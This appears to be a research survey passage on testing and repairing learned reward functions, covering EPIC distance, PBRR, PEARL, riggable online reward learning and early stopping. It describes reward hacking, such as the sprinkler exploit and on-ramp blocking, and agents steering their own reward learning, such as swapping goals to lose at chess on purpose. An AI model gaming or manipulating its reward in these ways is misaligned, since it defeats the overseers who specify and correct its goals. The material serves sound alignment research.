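Training agents to test a reward is slow, and the result depends on the training environment. Gleave and colleagues describe a person who ranks three states A, B, C from best to worst, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. An agent goes to A under either reward, so the error has no effect while A is reachable. If A becomes unreachable, an agent following the learned reward goes to C, the worst state, instead of B. If the ground-truth reward is available, comparing the two rewards directly can expose such errors.

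Subtracting one reward from the other is a poor comparison, because very different numbers can lead to the same best policy. Multiplying every reward by 10 makes no difference to the best policy, for example, and neither does *potential shaping*, which adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Here Φ assigns a number to each state, and γ is the factor by which each later reward counts less than the one before. The additions cancel along a trajectory except at its two ends. The changes in LunarLander's score S are a reward of this form with γ = 1.

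The EPIC distance (for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) ignores all such differences. It has two steps:

1. It removes potential shaping by replacing each reward R(s, a, s′) with R(s, a, s′) + γM(s′) − M(s) − γM. M(s) is the average reward for leaving state s with a randomly chosen action and next state, and M is the average of M(s) over randomly chosen states.
2. It calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of moves, called the *coverage distribution*. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2).

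To see the first step at work, take two states, X and Y, and a reward of 1 for every move into Y. Add shaping with Φ(X) = 0, Φ(Y) = 5 and γ = 0.9:

| Move | Original reward | With shaping | Either one after step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X to X | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| X to Y | 1 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Y to X | 0 | −5 | −0.5 |
| Y to Y | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The original and shaped rewards look unrelated but have an EPIC distance of 0. Uncorrelated rewards have a distance of about 0.71, and exactly opposite rewards have a distance of 1. A correlation of 0.99 gives a distance of 0.07.

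The choice of coverage distribution can change the result completely. Gleave and colleagues measured distances from the ground truth in PointMaze using moves from a random policy, from an expert and from a mixture of both. They also designed a reward, Mirage, to make such measurements misleading. It equals the ground truth everywhere except near one remote spot behind the wall, where it is higher than at the goal.

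| Reward | Distance, random policy | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return of new agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

For the three learned rewards, a low distance from the ground truth corresponded to a good return, regardless of which policy supplied the transitions used to measure it. Mirage was closer to the ground truth than any of them under the random policy and the expert, yet agents trained on it did about as badly as those trained on the worst AIRL reward. Only the mixture visited the remote spot often enough to reveal Mirage's error.

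Tien and colleagues found the same dependence in rewards that nobody had designed to mislead. They measured EPIC distances first on the labelled data and then on the behaviour of agents trained on the learned reward:

| Condition | Distance on labelled data | Distance on agents' behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller reward network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger reward network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Perfect labels (Feeding) | 0.165 | 0.130 |
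| Labels from the Stoc teacher (Feeding) | 0.136 | 0.164 |

The larger network and the noisy labels seemed to produce better rewards when judged on the labelled data, but they produced worse ones when judged by the agent's subsequent behaviour. To choose a useful coverage distribution, a researcher therefore needs to know which states the agent will visit, and that usually requires training it first.

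### When a small error allows a large loss

A theorem by Gleave and colleagues states how much an agent can lose by following the wrong reward. The *regret* of a policy is the ground-truth return it loses compared with the best policy. If D is the EPIC distance between the learned and ground-truth rewards, the best policy under the learned reward has a regret of at most

16 × K × ‖R‖ × D / (1 − γ)

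where ‖R‖ measures the overall size of the ground-truth rewards. K must be large enough that neither the best policy under the ground-truth reward nor the best under the learned reward makes any move, at any time, more than K times as often as the move occurs in the coverage distribution.

The usefulness of the bound depends on K. The theorem gives no guarantee if the coverage distribution leaves out a move that one of these policies makes, because no K is large enough. If the distribution includes the move but only rarely, K is large. With γ = 0.99, ‖R‖ = 1, K = 100 and a distance of only 0.01, the bound is 1,600. This is uninformative if all rewards lie between −1 and 1, because no two policies can then differ by more than 200. Mirage has this problem because its best policy goes straight to a place that the random policy almost never visits.

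Even with good coverage, a small EPIC distance does not guarantee a small loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. *STARC* (2023) proves that no measure of EPIC's type is sound in this sense, because much of a reward may have nothing to do with the agent's choices.

For example, suppose an outdoor robot gets +10 in good weather and −10 in bad weather, plus +0.1 or −0.1 depending on its action. It cannot influence the weather. A learned reward has the weather term right but the sign of the action term wrong. If both kinds of weather and both actions are equally common in the data, the correlation between the rewards is about 0.9998 and the EPIC distance is only 0.01. Yet the best policy under the learned reward is the worst one under the true reward. Gleave and colleagues' bound still holds because it grows with the overall size of the rewards, which here comes almost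 entirely from the weather.

EPIC's first step causes another problem for learned rewards because it averages over randomly paired states, including jumps that the environment does not allow. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) point out in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that this uses the learned reward outside its training data, where its values are inaccurate. The EPIC distance can therefore be large because of moves that no agent will make. In McKinney and colleagues' ten-by-ten grid, the distance began to rise after 400,000 steps of sampler training, yet the relearners did no worse. Researchers are still working on how to compare rewards when the data contain few of the possible moves, as in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025).

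Outside a benchmark there is usually no ground-truth reward to measure against. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned with different methods or data and placing more trust in those that agree. Agreement is weak evidence that the rewards are correct if they were learned from the same recordings, because causal confusion can make all of them depend on the same wrong feature.

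## Keeping the reward open to correction, and what it costs

A test can show that a frozen reward is wrong, but correcting it takes new labels and a reward model that can still learn from them. Bewley and Lecue spread their labels over training, yet their algorithm could still get stuck with splits it had made in the first few updates.

### Rebuilding the reward model

At each update, the algorithm started from its existing tree, then added and removed splits. The first split divides the whole space in two, and later splits only divide those parts further. Pruning merges two boxes at a time from the bottom of the tree up, so the algorithm can remove the first split only after removing every split beneath it. A poor first split based on 20 labels can therefore still be at the top of the tree when there are 600.

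The revised algorithm in *Reward Learning with Trees* avoids this by growing a new tree from a single box at each update, using every label collected so far. The new trees still tend to stabilise, because each update's new labels make up a smaller share of the data. With 1,000 labels spread over 200 episodes, an update adds about five labels, which is roughly 5% of the total at episode 20 and 0.5% at episode 200.

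The published figures compare two rules for choosing splits, so they do not isolate the effect of regrowing. The old rule reduces the variation of scores within boxes, and the new one reduces the number of labels the tree predicts wrongly. On a scale where 0 matches training on the ground-truth reward and 1 matches a random policy, the new rule improved the median result from 0.28 to 0.12 on a formation-flying task, from 0.13 to 0.04 on a chase task and from 0.06 to 0.05 on a landing task.

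Neural networks may need rebuilding less, since training can shift all of a network's values a little at a time. The networks in the same experiments apparently kept their weights between updates, and their medians of 0.00, −0.03 and 0.01 were better than the trees' on every task.

### Planning with a model of the environment

Correcting the reward doesn't help until the agent's behaviour changes too. Bewley and Lecue's agent used soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns estimates of how much future reward each action will bring. Every change to the learned reward puts these estimates out of date, and the agent has to train for a while to correct them.

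The later aircraft experiments replaced SAC with PETS, an algorithm that learns to predict which state will follow each action. As Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) set it up in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, PETS chooses each action in four steps:

1. It draws 20 possible sequences of ten actions.
2. It predicts the states that each sequence would lead to and adds up their learned rewards.
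3. It moves its sampling towards the five best sequences and draws again, for ten rounds in all.
4. It takes the first action of the resulting plan, then plans again from the next state.

Because the learned reward enters only in step 2, the predictions of states remain valid when the reward changes, and the next plan already follows the new reward. Suppose the best box in FoodLava shrinks and its lower edge moves from y = 7.5 to y = 8. A planner at y = 7.8 would immediately compute a higher reward for moving up, whereas SAC would still assign a high value to its old stopping place until it had trained on the new reward.

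On the formation-flying task, SAC needed about 50,000 episodes to match what PETS achieved in 200. The SAC run took nine hours, compared with 25 to 60 minutes for PETS, and a human labeller would have spent most of those nine hours waiting for the next batch. Bewley and colleagues also trained the state predictor in advance on 100,000 random moves and then kept it fixed, which avoided the convergence problems that can arise when two learning processes interact.

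Training in advance worked because random flying is enough to show how the simulated aircraft responds to its controls. It would probably work less well for a robot that has to scratch an itch, since random movements would rarely touch the right spot. Planning only ten steps ahead is another limitation. The aircraft episodes lasted at most 25 steps, but a FoodLava agent that starts 40 steps from the food would not reach any food in its plans. A planner also presumably responds to a new error in the reward as fast as to a correction. *Reward Learning with Trees* suggests that planning lowers the risk of an agent settling too early, but does not measure this effect.

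### Repairing a reward that a person wrote

Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), the method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, starts from a formula that a person has written and learns only a correction to it. The idea is that a formula can lead to terrible behaviour even if it is wrong about only a few situations. PBRR repeats four steps:

1. It trains an agent on the formula plus the current correction, which starts at zero.
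2. It records trajectories from this agent and from a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations.
3. A labeller compares every trajectory from the agent with every trajectory from the reference policy.
4. PBRR resets the correction, a neural network, and refits it to all the labels so far.

Write g(A) for the total correction along trajectory A. The loss has three parts:

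loss = preference loss
+ λ₁ × average of [g(A)² + g(B)²] over pairs the formula ranks correctly
+ λ₂ × average of g(preferred)² over pairs the formula ranks wrongly

The preference loss is the usual cross-entropy loss, applied to the formula plus the correction. The λ₁ term penalizes changes where the formula already agrees with the labels. Where the formula disagrees, the λ₂ term penalizes raising the reward of the preferred trajectory, so the correction mostly lowers the reward of the other one. Both λ₁ and λ₂ equal 10 divided by the number of pairs that the formula ranks correctly, so both penalties weaken as labels accumulate.

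The tomato grid world shows why the direction of the correction matters. One cell contains a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes look watered, and the formula rewards the agent for standing there. The reference policy waters only three tomatoes. Suppose the formula gives the sprinkler a return of 10 and the reference route a return of 3, while a route past six tomatoes, which nobody has compared, would get 6. The labeller prefers the reference route to the sprinkler. Two corrections fit this label equally well:

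| Trajectory | Formula | Raise the preferred route | Lower the sprinkler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprinkler | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Reference route, three tomatoes | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Six tomatoes, not yet compared | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Both corrections put the reference route 2 points ahead of the sprinkler, so both give a preference loss of 0.13. But the agent copies the reference route after the first correction and waters six tomatoes after the second. When the experimenters ran PBRR with only the preference loss, the learned reward became too high along the reference route, and the agent did not explore the tomatoes on the other side of the grid.

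A competing repair method failed on the same grid because it compared the agent's trajectories only with each other. All of them led toward the sprinkler, and the labels favoured those that passed more tomatoes on the way. The learned reward along that route kept rising, and the agent never went anywhere else.

The other three tests also start from plausible but flawed formulas. In traffic control, the formula rewards high average speed, so the self-driving cars block an on-ramp to keep motorway traffic moving fast. In pandemic policy, the formula leaves out the political damage from lockdowns, and the agent keeps strict rules when few people are infected. In glucose monitoring, the formula puts the cost of treatment ahead of the patient's health.

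After two rounds of labels, PBRR had a much higher ground-truth return than every alternative on three of the four tasks, and on traffic control it tied with learning a reward from scratch. By the end it matched or beat all the alternatives on every task, and it always did better than its reference policy. The results are averages over three seeds, with simulated labels. Replacing PBRR's three-part loss with the plain preference loss made it less stable and lowered its returns on all four tasks. Competing repair methods given the three-part loss matched PBRR only on traffic control, so the comparisons with a reference policy also matter.

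PBRR is best suited to formulas that score behaviour too high. If the formula scores the best behaviour too low, the repair can stall. Suppose a seventh tomato lies on a route that the formula wrongly scores at 5. After the repair, the agent takes the route worth 6, and the labels confirm that this beats the reference route. The formula already ranks those two routes correctly, so it doesn't change and the agent never tries the better route. The loop between policy and labels tends to preserve this kind of underestimate. A version of PBRR with extra exploration has a proven limit on its total regret, but the experiments did not use it. It has to keep track of every policy that might still be the best, which is impractical for these tasks. The weakness is not always serious. PBRR still did best on the glucose task, where the formula penalises healthy treatment because of its cost.

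### Exploring where a model is confidently wrong

PBRR finds errors by comparing the agent with a reference policy, while *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) uses the model's own prediction errors. The paper covers systems that choose between answers from different language models for users whose tastes change. Standard exploration methods try options they are uncertain about, and their uncertainty about a feature of the options only falls as data accumulate. If a user's taste in that feature then changes, the model is wrong but too certain to explore.

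PEARL can raise the uncertainty again, but only when a prediction error is larger than the user's recent average, and never above the starting value. In a simplified example, a model scores answers by their length and formality. Its uncertainty about each falls from 1 to 1/√100, or 0.1, after 99 observations. A user who liked short answers now wants long ones, and a prediction is off by 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. PEARL adds an amount proportional to the squared error to the squared uncertainty about length. With a proportionality constant of 1, the squared uncertainty rises from 0.01 to about 0.37, so the uncertainty rises to 0.61. The uncertainty about formality stays at 0.1.

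Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested PEARL on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated answers from 21 language models, and changed some of the users' preferences partway through. With moderate changes, PEARL scored 4 points higher than a model that kept learning but did not explore, always choosing the answer it predicted to be best. It scored 3 to 10 points higher than methods that forget old data about all features equally. When preferences were stable, PEARL did about as well as the model that did not explore. Models that stopped learning before the change scored 0.480, less than the 0.537 from choosing at random.

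That last comparison is a warning about freezing, but the frozen models had been right about the users and became outdated, whereas the FoodLava reward was wrong from the start. PEARL's task is also easier, because each choice does not affect which choices come next. After the initial training, users score each chosen answer instead of comparing two answers. PEARL can also discover an error about an option only after choosing it, so no surprising error will reveal a good state that looks like nothing the agent visits.

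### Fifty rounds of new labels

More labels on the agent's current behaviour do not always correct the reward. Tien and colleagues, whose robots spun their arms or moved a spoon behind a patient's head, tested whether continued labelling would prevent such failures. They began with a reward learned from fixed recordings and an agent trained on it, then repeated three steps 50 times:

1. They recorded ten trajectories from the latest agent.
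2. A program labelled every pair of new trajectories and every pair of a new and an old one.
3. They trained the existing reward for ten more passes over the enlarged dataset, and the existing policy for 100 more iterations.

With the largest dataset, which has 324 trajectories, the first round would add 10 × 324 + 45 = 3,285 labels. The reward still predicted test labels very accurately, but the agent's ground-truth return and success rate remained poor.

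This is a serious problem for the view that early freezing is the main cause of bad rewards. The labels were plentiful and covered the agent's latest behaviour, and many compared that behaviour with better trajectories. One possible explanation is that the experimenters adjusted the old reward in each round instead of rebuilding it, so early errors may have persisted, as they did in the extended trees. PBRR, by contrast, resets its correction every round. Nobody has compared the two procedures directly on the robot tasks, so this explanation remains a guess.

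Tien and colleagues call the test preliminary and still think repeated labelling may reduce some of these failures. They are less hopeful about rewards that depend on something the learner cannot observe, such as the food on the spoon.

### The cost of labels and a moving target

PBRR needs fewer labels than its competitors, but it still needs many. Each round uses 361 comparisons in the tomato grid and traffic control, 1,521 in glucose monitoring and 6,241 in pandemic policy. PBRR was ahead after two rounds. At ten labels a minute, the rate Bewley and Lecue assumed, a person would take about 72 minutes to label those two rounds in the tomato grid and almost 21 hours in pandemic policy. The pandemic comparisons would also be harder than choosing between two short clips, because each trajectory covers 192 decisions about lockdown rules.

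Every round also requires training an agent on the new reward, which takes 100,000 simulated steps in the tomato grid and 8 million in traffic control with the published settings. The experimenters had already shortened training to make repeated rounds practical.

Updating the reward can make the agent worse, even if labels and computation are free. In the PBRR experiments, several competing methods got worse after some rounds of new labels, because a small change in the reward can cause a large change in behaviour. In the three-state example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, raising one learned reward from just below 0.99 to just above it switches the agent from the best possible policy to the worst. An experimenter could use a ground-truth reward to identify the round that produced the best agent, but there is no simple way to do this without one. PBRR was more stable than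 the other methods on three of the four tasks, so the instability depends partly on the method.

### When the agent can influence its own reward

An agent may also influence which reward it learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study an agent that learns its reward while maximising it. The agent plans to score well on whatever reward it will have learned by the end, so it can gain by steering the learning towards a reward that is easy to satisfy.

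They define two properties that would prevent this:

- A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent's actions cannot change the average of the reward functions it might end up with, weighted by their probabilities. If they can, the process is riggable.
- A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the correct reward depends only on facts about the environment. The agent's actions can then reveal those facts sooner or later but cannot change which reward is correct.

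Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be influenced. The running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. The banker goal pays 10 and the doctor goal pays 1, because success as a banker is easier. The same way of learning can have either property, or neither, depending on what the parents would say:

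| The parents' answers | Goal after asking the mother | Goal after asking the father | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same, banker or doctor with equal odds | Even odds | Even odds | Uninfluenceable |
| Independent, each with equal odds | Even odds | Even odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

When the answers are independent, the child cannot favour either career in advance. But if the parents disagree, the goal depends on which of them the child asks, so the child is not discovering a fact about the world.

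A riggable process can make an agent accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point under either goal. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point from asking the father. But asking the father would score higher under both the banker goal (10 instead of 9) and the doctor goal (1 instead of 0). Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts such a loss. Any riggable process can lead to one under some relabelling of the possible rewards.

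An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. The odds of being rewarded for a white win remain 50%, so the process is unriggable. The agent still makes the swap, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

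The proposed remedy is *counterfactual*. The agent has to maximise the reward it would have learned if it had followed a fixed default policy, whatever it actually does. Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a grid of four by three cells, with the parents, some money and a stethoscope in different cells and a cost of 0.1 per move. The default policy was to walk to the mother, so her answer counted as correct. They trained each agent 1,000 times:

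| The parents' answers | Ordinary agent, by its own reward | Ordinary agent, by the correct reward | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary agent knows what the mother will say but asks her anyway, because only her answer sets banker as its goal. In the second, it avoids both parents, even though it could already predict the answer. Without an answer, it treats the two goals as equally likely, so taking the money seems to be worth half of 10, whereas asking would leave it with the doctor goal.

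These agents make plans that include the moment when they learn their reward. In the usual preference-learning loop, the agent maximises the current learned reward within one episode and the labels come later, so it has much less reason to influence the labels. Armstrong and colleagues still apply their warning to learning from human feedback, because people have biases that an agent could exploit even by accident. Behaviour that merely looks good to a labeller gets a higher learned reward, whether or not the agent planned it.

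The conditions are also hard to combine with open-ended correction. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a process that people can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable, and an uninfluenceable one requires people to decide a great deal in advance. In preference learning, the closest equivalent of the counterfactual remedy is offline learning, in which people label only recordings that the agent had no part in making. This gives up the labels on new behaviour that would reveal the agent's mistakes. Freezing the reward also removes any reason to steer later labels, but it leaves existing errors in place.

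### Three meanings of stopping early

Stopping early might also limit the harm from errors in a learned reward, but the phrase can refer to three different things:

| What stops | What can continue | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the reward to the current labels | Labelling and training the agent | Tien and colleagues |
| All updates to the reward (freezing) | Training the agent | Bewley and Lecue |
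| Training the agent | Labelling and updating the reward | *Repairing Reward Functions* |

Tien and colleagues stopped fitting the reward once its loss on held-out labels had not improved for ten passes through the data. This is a standard way to keep a network from memorising its training labels. It did not prevent the failures on the robot tasks, because the held-out labels came from the same kind of behaviour as the training labels.

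The case for ending the agent's training is stronger, because an agent needs time to find and exploit errors in its reward. The decline with longer training in the glucose task fits this explanation. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) extend this argument to rewards that depend only on outcomes. An untrained robot with the wrong goal falls over and does little harm, but a highly capable one could rearrange the world to satisfy that goal. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed reward of this kind will cause a catastrophe unless people supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. A choice between two clips provides at most one bit, so 600 choices provide at most 600. To avoid catastrophe, they propose limiting the agent's capability, which under the same conditions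 can also lead to valuable results.

This is an argument against training an agent too well on a reward that no longer changes, so it does not support freezing a reward early and continuing to train on it, as happened in Bewley and Lecue's failed runs. To follow Marklund and colleagues' advice after freezing the reward, an experimenter would have to stop training the agent soon afterwards or limit what it can do in some other way.

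A theorem in the PBRR paper also suggests when freezing might be reasonable. If an update leaves the agent's policy unchanged, the labels already include comparisons between that policy and the reference policy. A reward can fit all those labels and still make the policy optimal only if the policy is at least as good as the reference. The proof assumes error-free labels that follow regret, comparisons of every trajectory the two policies can produce, and an agent that finds the best policy for its reward. Even then, the policy is only guaranteed to be as good as the reference, which may be mediocre. Still, it is practical to let the agent adapt to the last update and have someone label the resulting behavior before freezing the reward. None of Bewley and Lecue's runs included this step.
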